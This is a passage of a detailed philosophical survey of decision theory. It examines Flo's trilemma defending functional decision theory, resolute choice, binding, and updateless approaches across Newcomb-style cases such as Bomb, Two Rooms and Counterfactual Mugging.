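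*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of FDT by a writer known to her readers as Flo, uses a similar principle called Causal/Evidential Dominance. It requires an agent to prefer one act to another if the first is certain, both causally and evidentially, to bring a better outcome. Causal certainty means that each act would bring about its outcome, and evidential certainty means that the agent is sure of each outcome given that she performs the act. Followers of CDT and EDT can both accept the principle because it applies only where causes and evidence agree. Taking Left violates it, and so does leaving the $1,000 in Transparent Newcomb when the million is visible.

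Flo thinks Bomb adds nothing to Transparent Newcomb except more frightening stakes. One could embarrass two-boxers in the same way by offering eternal bliss to anyone the predictor expects to take one box, and an extra cent for taking both. But raising the stakes is a reasonable way to test a principle that is meant to hold without exception.

She also answers the complaint that a follower of FDT dies every time in Bomb, since the story stipulates that the predictor erred. She compares this to describing a favourable bet on a coin, adding that the coin will land tails, and blaming a theory for accepting the bet. The comparison is imperfect because the agent can see the bomb, whereas the bettor does not know how the coin will land.

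### Five principles that cannot all be true

Flo's main defence of FDT is that Causal/Evidential Dominance conflicts with four other principles that are also hard to give up:

- **Statewise Dominance.** Take a question whose answer the agent's choice cannot affect. If she would think one act at least as good as another whatever answer she learned, and better for some answer, she should prefer it before she learns the answer.
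- **The Guaranteed Principle.** She should prefer a decision that offers her a known sum to one that forces a smaller sum on her. This is Spencer's principle.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers B to A and C to B, she should prefer C to A.
- **Continuity.** If one outcome lies between two others in value, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as getting it for certain.

Flo accepts that Continuity fails for infinite goods such as eternity in heaven, but the proof does not involve any.

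It uses Flo's version of Two Rooms, in which the agent chooses between $35 in Room 1 and the Frustrater in Room 2, and the predictor acts only after she enters Room 2. One box now always holds $100 and the other nothing. If the predictor expects her to take the envelope, which holds $40, he tosses a coin to decide which box gets the $100. The agent prefers an even chance of $100 to a sure $40. Suppose she satisfies every principle except perhaps Spencer's.

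1. *She prefers more chances of the same prize.* Imagine two tickets that each pay $100 or nothing. The blue ticket pays whenever the red one does, and in some other cases too. If she knew that one of those other cases had come about, Causal/Evidential Dominance would require her to prefer the blue ticket. In every other case, the tickets pay the same. So by Statewise Dominance, she prefers the blue ticket before she knows which case she is in.

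2. *In Room 2, she prefers a box to the envelope.* One of the boxes must be at least 50 per cent likely, in her opinion, to hold the $100. Suppose she gives box A a 60 per cent chance. Now imagine a ticket that pays $100 if A holds the money and a random device with a 5/6 chance of success also succeeds. It has a 50 per cent chance of paying, so she prefers it to the $40. Box A pays whenever the ticket does and sometimes when it does not, so she prefers A to the ticket. By Transitivity, she prefers A to the $40.

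3. *Room 2 will almost certainly bring her nothing.* She will take a box, and the predictor will have foreseen which one and left it empty. Her chance of getting $100 is no higher than his error rate.

4. *At the door, she prefers Room 1.* Causal/Evidential Dominance places a sure $35 above nothing and below a sure $100. By Continuity, some chance of $100 is exactly as good to her as the $35. If she values dollars linearly, that chance is 35 per cent. If the predictor errs less often than this, Room 2 gives her a lower chance of the $100, so she prefers Room 1.

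5. *This violates the Guaranteed Principle.* Room 2 offers her a known $40, and Room 1 forces her to take $35.

So no agent can satisfy all five principles. Flo assumes that Transitivity and Continuity are not in dispute, which leaves three principles that a theory might give up.

| Theory | Principle it gives up | Choice that shows this |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Guaranteed Principle | Takes $35 in Room 1 when $40 is available in Room 2 |
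| EDT | Statewise Dominance | Takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, but would take both whatever she learned about its contents |
| FDT | Causal/Evidential Dominance | Leaves the visible $1,000, and takes the box with the visible bomb |

The stakes in this proof can be made as frightening as those in Bomb. Suppose Room 1 contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the envelope contains a cookie. One of the boxes brings a year of torment followed by death, and the other brings so many years of bliss that an even chance of getting them is better than a cookie. A follower of CDT foresees that she would choose a box and get the torment, so she walks into Room 1 and burns to death, although she could have had the cookie. Flo points out that every follower of CDT in this situation burns to death, while a follower of FDT who faces Bomb almost never does.

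Followers of EDT escape this, but Flo thinks that giving up Statewise Dominance has bad results too. These agents pay not to hear the prediction in Newcomb's problem, and they pay the blackmailer who writes about termites. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) mentions a related principle from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve: if someone can infer that a particular option would look best to her whatever she learned, she should choose it now. Greene observes that this only requires the agent to make the same choice whether the box is closed or transparent, so she can satisfy it by taking one box in both cases.

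### Is the proof sound?

The proof works, with some repairs. Flo writes that at most three of the five principles can be true, but she proves only that they cannot all be true, and she says that each theory keeps four of them. Her fourth step also swaps the chances of the best and worst outcomes, which the version above corrects. The proof also assumes, without saying so, that acts certain to have the same outcome are equally good, that the agent can compare real options with imaginary tickets, and that the predictor's reliability does not depend on which room she enters. None of these assumptions is very controversial.

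It is less clear that FDT keeps Statewise Dominance. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem considered only what the agent would do without knowing what was in the closed box, and someone unexpectedly tells her what is in it. FDT then implies that she should take both boxes whatever she hears, because the predictor did not model the choice she now faces. Yet if nobody had told her, she would have taken only the closed box. This looks like the same violation that Flo attributes to EDT. It does not harm her, since learning the contents lets her collect an extra $1,000, and she would not pay to avoid learning them. But giving up Causal/Evidential Dominance may still not be enough to make FDT consistent with the other four principles.

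Another assumption, in the third step, matters more for resolute choice. The agent at the door predicts that she will take whichever option she prefers when she reaches the boxes. None of the five principles requires her to choose this way. Sophisticated choosers reason like this, and their reasoning depends on separability. A resolute chooser who takes the envelope as planned satisfies the Guaranteed Principle, just as a resolute follower of EDT can refuse to pay the termite blackmailer. Resoluteness therefore exposes a gap in the case against CDT and EDT.

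### The argument for one-boxing

Flo's reply is that the same resoluteness justifies one-boxing in Transparent Newcomb. Spelled out in full, her argument runs as follows:

1. If it was rational for an agent to adopt a plan, it can be rational for her to carry it out, even when another act would then be better for her.
2. An agent learns today that she will face Transparent Newcomb tomorrow. The predictor has not yet made his prediction.
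3. According to both CDT and EDT, her best plan is to take only the box with the million if she finds it full.
4. So if she finds it full tomorrow, it can be rational for her to leave the $1,000.
5. Taking both boxes would then be certain, both causally and evidentially, to bring her $1,000 more.
6. So anyone who defends CDT or EDT by appealing to resolute plans must give up Causal/Evidential Dominance, and cannot use it as an objection to FDT.

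The third premise follows from the figures given earlier, $990,010 for a plan to take only the full box and $11,000 for a plan to take both. Flo says only that the agent hears about the problem a day ahead, but if the agent follows CDT, the premise also requires that the prediction come after she has made her plan.

Flo stipulates that the agent has no way to force herself to take one box, to deceive herself, or to trick the predictor. She can become a millionaire only by deciding to leave the $1,000, and she can decide this only if she thinks it is rational. She therefore cannot do what the hitchhiker did when she let the lawyer hold her savings.

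Flo then imagines the agent arguing with her future self. The future self points out that the million is either there or not, and that she would be foolish to leave the $1,000 either way. The present self replies that she will almost certainly be a millionaire if her future self can simply choose to leave it. Flo thinks that neither perspective should automatically take priority, because they belong to the same person. She favours the earlier one because it makes the agent better off in general, and sees little in favour of the later one except that it feels rational. This is unfair to two-boxers, who can point out that acting on the later perspective makes the agent $1,000 richer whatever is in the box. But the numbered argument does not depend on which perspective is better, because a defender who appeals to resolute plans has already agreed that the earlier one can prevail.

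Causal/Evidential Dominance is about what an agent should prefer, so such a defender could keep it by saying that the agent rightly prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 but is rational to follow her plan instead of her preference. This would not save the objection to FDT, because a follower of FDT could also say that she would prefer not to burn but is rational to take Left. The principle becomes an objection only if a critic adds that rational agents do what they prefer, and a resolute chooser denies this.

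The first premise is the easiest to challenge, because not every resolute plan involves a certain loss. In Two Rooms, the agent who takes the envelope gives up an even chance of $100 for a sure $40, and the box she preferred might have given her nothing. The homeowner who refuses to pay the termite blackmailer chooses what would be worse news, but refusing saves her $1,000. Neither violates Causal/Evidential Dominance. But the hitchhiker who pays in town certainly loses $1,000, and a trading system that refuses to pay once the virus is out certainly loses $50 million more than if it had paid. Someone who uses resoluteness to defend these last two choices has already given up Causal/Evidential Dominance before considering Transparent Newcomb. If they use it only in Two Rooms, they have to explain why a plan can justify giving up a good chance of more money but not a certainty of it.

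A follower of CDT who accepts the argument also loses a simple case for two-boxing. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a discussion of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, traces that case to a principle called Could-Have-Done-Better, which says that an agent should not choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. The resolute one-boxer also violates this principle. The paper reports Ahmed's argument that whatever supports the principle for single acts also supports a version for sequences of choices. That would be a problem for a follower of CDT who is not resolute, because she violates the sequential version in Two Rooms.

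She could still defend two-boxing in other ways. Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle that the standard argument for two-boxing depends on, and base their own argument on a connection between rational choice, guidance and maximising actual value. A resolute follower of CDT can also take both boxes when she meets Newcomb's problem without warning, because she has no earlier plan to follow.

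### Who can still object to FDT

The argument does not affect people who never appeal to resoluteness. Spencer denies that an agent at the door of Room 1 can choose what she will do in Room 2, so he can consistently accept Causal/Evidential Dominance. A follower of CDT who thinks that taking the $35 is the best a rational agent can do can consistently accept it too.

It does not apply to MacAskill either. He distinguishes judging acts from judging dispositions or decision procedures, and points out that the best procedure for reaching a goal need not be to aim at it directly. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent's king, but she will play better if she follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, one can hold that it is best to be disposed to take one box and still judge that taking one box is irrational. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and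 Soares never make clear whether FDT is a standard for acts, dispositions or decision procedures, although the claim that its followers get the most utility depends on the answer. A defender of CDT who adopts his distinction can still use Bomb against FDT, but she cannot then say that taking the envelope in Room 2 is rational because it was part of a good plan.

Even people who have to give up Causal/Evidential Dominance do not have to accept FDT. Flo gives the example of Gauthier, whose test compares keeping a plan with having made no commitment. In Transparent Newcomb, an agent who leaves the $1,000 gets $1,000,000, whereas she would have expected $11,000 without a commitment, so by this test she should keep to her plan. In Bomb, she would have paid $100 without a commitment, which is far better than burning to death, so her commitment to take Left lapses as soon as she sees the bomb.

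| | Transparent Newcomb, million visible | Bomb visible in Left |
|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT without a plan | Take both boxes | Pay $100 for Right |
| Resolute, by Gauthier's test | Leave the $1,000 | Pay $100 for Right |
| Resolute, by the rule that a plan binds if it was best when adopted | Leave the $1,000 | Take Left |
| FDT | Leave the $1,000 | Take Left |

An agent who follows Gauthier's test loses $100 almost every time, because the predictor foresees that she would take Right and plants the bomb. Many people would think that a fair price. They can still regard Bomb as a counterexample to FDT, as long as they rely on their judgement about the case and not on a principle that would also condemn leaving the $1,000.

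MacAskill has other objections to FDT that the argument does not answer. In one, the predictor relies on statistics instead of modelling the agent's reasoning. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and English people both, and the predictor might know only where the agent comes from. FDT would then treat the link between the agent's choice and the prediction as only a correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for adopting FDT, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

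He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one would omit it, and omit it wherever an ordinary one would show it. If the sign has its usual meaning, the two calculators compute different things, but if it means the opposite in that country, they compute the same thing in different notation. MacAskill sees no deeper fact that could decide between these descriptions. If he is right, it may also be unclear whether a predictor has run the agent's own procedure, and therefore unclear what FDT recommends.

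A resolute follower of CDT can ignore both problems. She needs to know only whether making a plan today would influence the prediction. If the predictor will scan her brain tonight, her plan would influence it, so she plans to leave the $1,000. She plans to take both boxes if he goes by her nationality, because her plan would not change the prediction. Someone who wants the million in Transparent Newcomb may therefore find resolute choice a simpler way to get it than FDT.

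FDT has an advantage over resolute choice when the agent has had no chance to plan. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT's followers need no binding precommitments because they can adopt the best disposition when they need it. The argument for resolute one-boxing starts from an announcement that gives the agent time to plan, so it does not cover an agent who first hears of Transparent Newcomb when she sees the million.

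*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to bridge the gap with a single general commitment that people make now, the "great commitment". They resolve always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, even in situations they have not foreseen. According to the post, this leads to the same choices as FDT, including taking Left in Bomb, and almost nobody has to worry about predictors who modelled them before they made the commitment. But the post does not claim that carrying out the commitment is rational, which the argument for resolute one-boxing requires. It describes the project as working out how we should make our future selves irrational, and a critic of FDT can agree that this is sometimes worth doing.

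Spencer's case against CDT also gives FDT some support. He holds that a rational agent never needs to protect herself from her own dispositions. A follower of FDT meets this standard in Two Rooms, because she expects to take the envelope and so has no reason to avoid Room 2. She meets it even in front of the bomb, where she would refuse a device that made her take Right, since a predictor who foresaw its effect would have planted the bomb for that reason. This shows that she is consistent, but an onlooker who wished her well would still want her to have the device.

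### Earlier arguments for one-boxing

Transparent Newcomb and the idea that a good disposition can justify a disadvantageous act are both older than FDT. Greene finds the problem in a paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which the agent takes the contents of the closed box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Greene also quotes a 1986 passage in which Gauthier counts a disposition as rational if and only if an agent who has it can expect her choices to bring at least as much utility as they would if she had any other. Gauthier discussed Newcomb's predictor in a 1989 paper. By his 1986 standard, an agent should be disposed to leave the $1,000, because agents with that disposition usually find the million. Greene groups this view with McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* and Christopher Meacham's 2010 theory. All three are attempts to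 connect rationality more closely with success than standard decision theory does.

Greene thinks they lacked a worked-out account of why success should matter, and he offers one by comparing decision theory with experimental science. A pharmacologist tests a drug by varying the treatment and observing its effect on the disease. A decision theorist can likewise ask how well an agent would do if we varied something about her and held fixed everything it does not influence, and the answer depends on what we vary.

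Greene illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem from the philosopher James Joyce. On Monday, a rich psychologist offers a woman $1,000. He tells her that last Friday he predicted whether she would accept, and that he paid $1,000,000 into her bank account if he expected her to refuse. If we vary only her act, accepting always leaves her $1,000 richer, because the balance is already settled. If we vary the theory she uses to decide, the psychologist's prediction changes too, and a theory that tells her to refuse usually leaves her with $1,000,000. Telling her the balance before she chooses does not change either result.

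On this account, two-boxers and one-boxers can agree about causes and still disagree about what to evaluate. Someone can take one box in both versions of the problem without adopting EDT or any unusual view of causation. But a two-boxer can reply that on Monday the woman is choosing an act, not a theory, and that it is too late for a different theory to change what is in her account. Greene has to persuade her that theories are the right thing to vary. Flo's argument requires less, because she addresses people who already accept that a good plan can justify an act that is no longer advantageous.

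In his dissertation, *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) traced the standard view to the idea that the present is special. Under standard decision theory, the perspective an agent has when she acts has authority over her other perspectives. Flo's agent disputes that authority with her future self.

Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, also defend one-boxing by looking beyond the moment of choice. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which is effective only if the player follows through after the ball has left the club. They argue that because a rational person's intentions cohere over time, her choice and the prediction have a common cause. They conclude that the standard argument for two-boxing is mistaken. A resolute one-boxer can instead accept that taking both boxes would bring her $1,000 more and still take only one because she planned to.

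## Replies to the one-boxing argument

Someone who uses resolute plans to defend CDT or EDT may still want to object that FDT makes people pass up certain gains. She then has to show what is wrong with the argument for resolute one-boxing, or find a narrower objection to FDT that the argument does not answer. The literature contains several possible replies, although most were developed with other problems in mind.

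### When the plan was made

A follower of CDT can point out that her plan helped produce the million. If she decides on Thursday to leave the $1,000, her decision influences what the predictor puts in the box if he scans her brain on Friday, but not if he scanned it on Wednesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer think followers of EDT would be hypocritical to complain that her view of one-boxing changes after the scan, because their own view changes in Transparent Newcomb when they see what is in the boxes.

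This lets her keep part of Causal/Evidential Dominance. She can say that an agent should never pass up a certain gain unless doing so is part of a plan that helped to bring about the agent's present situation. Under this principle, she may leave the $1,000 if she planned to before the scan. Taking Left in Bomb is still wrong, provided that the long-dead predictor made his prediction before she could plan anything, so she can still object to FDT for recommending it.

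The objection depends on the order of events. Suppose the predictor in Bomb were alive and explained the rules to the agent a day before simulating her. Planning to take Left would then almost certainly cause him to leave Left empty, which would save her $100. If she always adopts the plan that looks best at the outset, she will adopt this one and burn to death if he mistakenly puts the bomb in Left.

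The order of events helps a follower of EDT even less, because she can still make a useful plan after the prediction, as long as she hasn't seen the boxes. Planning to take Left whether or not it contains a bomb is excellent evidence that there is no bomb. A resolute follower of EDT who learns the rules before she looks in the boxes therefore takes Left, even if the predictor died long ago.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a case that makes the timing seem arbitrary. On Thursday, an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, with little reason to expect anything unusual. On Friday, a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. Under policy-CDT, she follows the policy she would have wanted to commit to before her first decision. That decision came on Thursday, when she could still influence the scan, so she takes one box. If nobody had offered her a peppermint,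 her first decision would have come on Saturday, and she would take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that followers of CDT may find it unacceptable for such a trivial decision to matter.

An agent who is bound only by plans she has actually made avoids this result. She made no plan about the boxes on Thursday, so she takes both on Saturday, with or without the peppermint. If she had heard about the game on Thursday and made a plan, she would take one. That difference is easier to defend, because a plan, unlike a peppermint, can change what the scanner finds. But then resoluteness doesn't help people who face a predictor without a plan. McClennen allows that a resolution someone would have made can also count. If so, the peppermint problem returns, because we have to decide when in the past she would have made it.

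The married-couple variant of the Adversarial Offer raises a similar question about whom a plan binds. One spouse decides on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and the first can safely keep the $0.20 only if the second will refuse both boxes. A single buyer could rely on her own resolution to refuse, but the second spouse has not resolved anything. If a plan binds because it is good for the person who made it, it is unclear why it shouldn't also bind a partner with the same beliefs, aims and bank account. But if it binds her only because she made it, its good effects cannot be the whole explanation.

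### Tying one's hands

Another reply is that it can be rational to force oneself to take one box, but not to take one box when free to take both. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) support such a view in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* with a case called Satan's Apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within an hour. Eve's first priority is to stay in the Garden of Eden, and her second priority is to eat as much apple as possible. She will have to leave if she takes infinitely many pieces.

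Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece will not affect which others she takes. If she takes only finitely many others, one more is harmless. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave the Garden anyway and may as well have the extra piece. She therefore takes every piece and loses the Garden. She could avoid this by irrevocably binding herself to stop after a million pieces. A plan she could revise would not help, because after a million pieces she would still have the same reason to take the next one. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational people can be punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

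Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that an agent who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But binding makes her later self something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without deciding to. On this view, a rational agent may end up taking one box, but she cannot rationally decide to take it. The reply therefore rejects the argument's first premise, that a good plan can make it rational to carry out a disadvantageous act.

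The philosopher Kenny Easwaran draws a similar distinction in a comment on the post that proposed the "great commitment". He thinks CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. He takes Newcomb's problem to show that the rational algorithm need not produce the rational act, much as the rules with the best consequences may forbid the act with the best consequences. In the online discussion *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one contributor also says that decision theories concern which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are desirable. Another objects that this settles the argument by definition.

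But the agent in Flo's argument cannot force herself to take only one box, so on this reply she takes both and almost certainly fails to get the million. The reply defends CDT only if such losses don't count against the theory.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls this assumption the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham rejects the principle because, even if Eve would have been fine had she been able to bind herself, she still needs advice about her actual situation, in which she cannot.

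He compares this to a case in which Death has predicted whether a man will go to Aleppo or Damascus, and will wait for him there. If the man had a coin whose fall Death could not predict, he could toss it and have an even chance of surviving. But this doesn't help us judge a theory's advice to a man without a coin. Meacham grants that a loss no theory could prevent without binding would not count against any particular theory. But some theories, including McClennen's, would keep Eve in the Garden, at least if she had planned to stop.

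Arntzenius and colleagues would answer that Eve decides about one piece at a time, never about the whole series. They think a rule for judging only the whole series could not motivate her at any point. This answer assumes that her earlier plan gives her no reason to refuse the next piece, which resolute choosers dispute.

Meacham also shows that the Binding Principle helps EDT more than CDT. In a case from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A follower of CDT ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees every time and expects to gain $7 over the series. A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox every time, because whether she is told she will win or lose,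 that bet has the better payoff, and she expects to lose $7.

A follower of EDT who could bind herself in advance would back the Yankees, so under the Binding Principle her loss is no objection to EDT. Binding also helps her in Transparent Newcomb. But it cannot help a follower of CDT if the predictor acted before she was born, because she cannot influence him. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Defenders of CDT who rely on binding therefore make it harder to answer the complaint that followers of EDT end up richer.

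Meacham distinguishes binding oneself through an extra option, such as hiring the hitchhiker's lawyer, from binding oneself through unusual willpower. He argues that willpower alone cannot make followers of a standard theory any richer. Someone who carries out a plan that requires an act the theory forbids has stopped following the theory. Strictly speaking, a resolute follower of CDT follows it when she compares plans but not when she acts, so someone who defends CDT by recommending resolve is defending a different theory.

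### Letting failed plans lapse

An agent who uses Gauthier's test can accept the one-boxing argument and still object to FDT, because by that test she should leave the $1,000 in Transparent Newcomb but pay the $100 in Bomb. She can also treat the test as a principle that she always follows and that FDT violates in Bomb.

The horror of the bomb makes it easy to overlook how much an agent can lose by following the principle. Suppose the threat in Left is a $200 fine instead of a bomb, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. An agent who would take Left even on seeing the fine nearly always finds Left empty, so she loses $2 on average. An agent who would pay $100 for Right on seeing the fine nearly always sees one, so she loses $99 on average.

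Before the prediction, the plan to take Left is clearly better. But if an agent adopts it and then sees the fine, following the plan would lose her $200, while without a plan she could have expected to lose only $99. Under Gauthier's test, she therefore need not follow it. The predictor can foresee this, so he puts the fine in Left, and she loses about $99. The test prevents her from using a plan that would save her $97 on average, just as it prevented the farmer from making his risky promise.

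If she expected to play many times, she could adopt a policy of taking Left, because the savings from other rounds would soon outweigh a $200 fine. No number of $100 savings could compensate an agent who has burned to death. This difference parallels Gauthier's distinction between ordinary and apocalyptic threats. But an agent who plays only once almost certainly pays $100, and she has to explain why Gauthier's concern for how well people's lives go doesn't favour the cheaper plan.

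### Resolve that stops at a certain loss

A defender of resolute choice who wants to keep Causal/Evidential Dominance unchanged could say that a resolute agent sometimes follows her plan even when another act has better prospects. She abandons the plan only if some other act is certain, both causally and evidentially, to bring her a better outcome.

This limited resoluteness is enough in Two Rooms and against the termite blackmailer, where following the plan never requires giving up a certain gain. It also lets the buyer in the Adversarial Offer refuse both boxes, since either might be empty. In the baseball case, it lets a follower of EDT keep backing the Yankees. If the predictor tells her she will win her bet, she is certain to get $2 given that she backs the Red Sox, but backing them would not make them win.

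So a defender can be resolute in these cases without having to leave the $1,000 in Transparent Newcomb. This directly answers Flo's claim that the same resoluteness supports both.

But with this restriction, resolve does not help the hitchhiker. Once she is in town, she is certain to be better off keeping the money, so her plan to pay no longer binds her. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert, unless she has the lawyer's help. The trading system likewise pays the researcher once the virus is out. A defender of the restriction may accept these results, since ordinary CDT has them too, but then resolve does not help in the case that best shows why someone would want it.

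The restriction also makes too much depend on certainty. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the driver's brother is watching the cash machine and will take $5,000 from anyone who cheats. Keeping the money is now worth an average of $999.995 more than paying. But keeping it is no longer certain to be better, so the plan binds her, the driver takes her to town, and she survives because of a risk that lowers the average value of cheating by half a cent. The defender could let a plan lapse when another act is almost certain to be better, but a tiny change in risk would then make a similar difference at whatever threshold the defender chose.

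An agent with this restriction also has a reason to avoid information. Suppose she follows CDT and plans before the prediction to take one box. If the box stays closed, her plan binds her and she expects $990,000. The box is probably full given that she takes one and probably empty given that she takes both, so taking both is not certain in both senses to be better. If the box is transparent and she sees the million, her plan lapses, so she can expect only $11,000. Before the prediction, she would therefore pay up to $979,000 to have the box closed. An ordinary follower of CDT would pay nothing, because she takes both boxes either way.

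One possible reason for the restriction is that the value of an uncertain prospect, unlike that of a guaranteed outcome, depends on the point of view from which one judges it, so a plan can settle which point of view to use. This explains why a plan might determine the choice between the envelope and a box, but not why the hitchhiker should ignore her point of view in the desert, from which paying was the only way to survive.

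### Accepting the losses

The simplest reply is to give up resoluteness, take the $35 in Room 1 and keep Causal/Evidential Dominance as an objection to FDT. A follower of CDT who does this can explain why her attitude to the envelope changes in Flo's version of Two Rooms. At the door, she wants to be someone who will take the envelope, because the predictor has not yet acted. Once he has acted, she can no longer influence what is in the boxes.

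Arntzenius and colleagues try to make such losses easier to accept. They imagine infinitely many advisers deciding for Eve, each in a separate cubicle and each responsible for one piece of apple. Every adviser cares only about Eve and knows that he cannot influence the others. Each should recommend taking his piece, and none makes a mistake by doing so, although their combined recommendations lose her the Garden. A person's decisions at different times may be related in the same way.

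The comparison fits best when someone's present decision has no influence on her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that such influence can matter. They imagine Fred, who must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. They think that if he can make himself more likely to say "1" by forming an intention at the start, he would be irrational not to. Arntzenius and colleagues can treat the two cases differently because Fred's intention only breaks ties, whereas the agent in front of the boxes prefers a box.

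In Spencer's version of Two Rooms and in the extended Adversarial Offer, the prediction comes before both decisions, so losing influence over it cannot explain why a follower of CDT changes her attitude. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this kind of inconsistency much worse than the one in Newcomb's problem. They also point out that ignoring sequences of choices would not remove the difficulty, because a follower of CDT loses money on average in the original Adversarial Offer, which involves only one choice.

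Accepting these losses also weakens a familiar argument for expected utility theory, which is that people who violate it can suffer a sure loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that some of the most influential arguments for the theory are of this kind. They think it would be odd to accept such arguments for expected utility theory but ignore them when they count against CDT. A follower of CDT who pays the $0.20 can still criticise the professor with cyclic preferences, but she needs a better reason than that the professor pays $20 for a contract she already had.

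A follower of CDT must also accept burning to death in the version of Two Rooms with the cookie. She can reply that Bomb is different, because a follower of FDT chooses the fire there despite having a safe box in front of her. In Two Rooms, the follower of CDT can only choose a room when she is at the door, and she knows that she would not take the cookie. Critics will answer that only her own theory prevents her from taking it.

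Followers of EDT who give up resoluteness have to accept paying the termite blackmailer and paying to avoid information.

### Policies nobody had occasion to adopt

In the views discussed so far, a plan matters because someone made it. Updateless decision theory, discussed earlier as a defence against blackmail, doesn't require anyone to have made a plan. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent follows the policy that is best by her prior beliefs, even if she never had an occasion to plan.

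Counterfactual Mugging shows how resolute choice differs from updatelessness. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicted that she would pay on tails. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent who first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails still pays. A resolute follower of CDT or EDT in the same position has no plan to follow and keeps her $100. If she had heard of the game before the toss, she would have planned to pay and would now do so. Under Gauthier's test, however, she could abandon that plan, since she would have lost nothing without it.

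Meacham's own theory, which he calls cohesive decision theory, is close to updateless choice. An agent performs the act that belongs to the best complete strategy, as judged by her initial beliefs. Meacham stresses that, unlike the theories of McClennen, Gauthier and Bratman, his requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. The agent still uses what she has learned, because a strategy specifies what to do in each possible state of belief. The peppermint makes no difference, because she always judges strategies by the same initial beliefs.

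The starting point itself is less clear. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first beliefs an agent happened to have, and prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. Critics ask why she should do what looks reasonable given those beliefs when she knows so much more now. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, the critics are assuming the standard theory.

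FDT also differs from resolute choice in that it evaluates plans neither causally nor evidentially. A resolute agent can do either, as can a follower of Meacham's theory. If a predictor modelled the agent before she was born, a resolute follower of CDT and a follower of the causal version of Meacham's theory cannot influence him, so they take both boxes. A follower of FDT takes one, because the predictor's model of her and her decision depend on the same procedure.

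FDT and updateless choice also differ slightly. Schmied, who proposed the great commitment in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, notes there that FDT as many people understand it does worse in a version of Counterfactual Mugging where the coin could never have landed any other way. Schmied's general commitment handles that version. But a reader of the post points out that the commitment would make someone updateless only about things she learns after making it.

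Schwarz objects to the wider idea of judging acts by how well people fare if they are disposed to perform them. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A demon has already tried to find out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. The demon put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take both boxes there, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take one. Everybody takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but people who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and people who would take two get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think that this demon is less fair than Newcomb's predictor, or that we are less likely to meet her.

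If an updateless agent thinks she is equally likely to face the original problem or the revenge problem, and both predictors are perfect, her best policy in the original is to take both boxes. This earns her $501,000 on average, compared with $500,500 for taking one. She should take one box only if she thinks the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the revenge problem.

One defence is that Newcomb's predictor responds to the choice the agent faces, while the demon responds to a choice she would make elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly defend Newcomb's problem by arguing that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. A reader of Schwarz's post argues that everyday life often rewards people others judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. Another contributor answers that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so many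 everyday cases may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz's criticism has less force against a resolute agent who knows which problem she will face. If she has heard that she will face Newcomb's predictor tomorrow, she can adopt the best plan for that occasion without asking whether being a one-boxer is generally beneficial. The criticism does apply to Gauthier's claim that a way of deliberating is rational if having it makes one's life go best, because a rich donor could reward people for breaking their commitments.

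### What each rule recommends

The table below compares the rules, assuming that predictors are highly reliable and that resolute agents make their plans when they first hear of the case. The column for Gauthier's test describes an agent who evaluates plans causally. In the hitchhiker and termite cases, she plans before anyone predicts her response.

A resolute follower of CDT departs from ordinary CDT only if she could influence the prediction when she made her plan. A resolute follower of EDT only needs to have made her plan before she saw the boxes or received the letter. She doesn't need a plan when the box is closed, and a follower of FDT never needs one. In Bomb, the entries for Left assume that the agent values her life at no more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

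| Case | Ordinary CDT | Resolute CDT | Resolute EDT | Gauthier's test | FDT |
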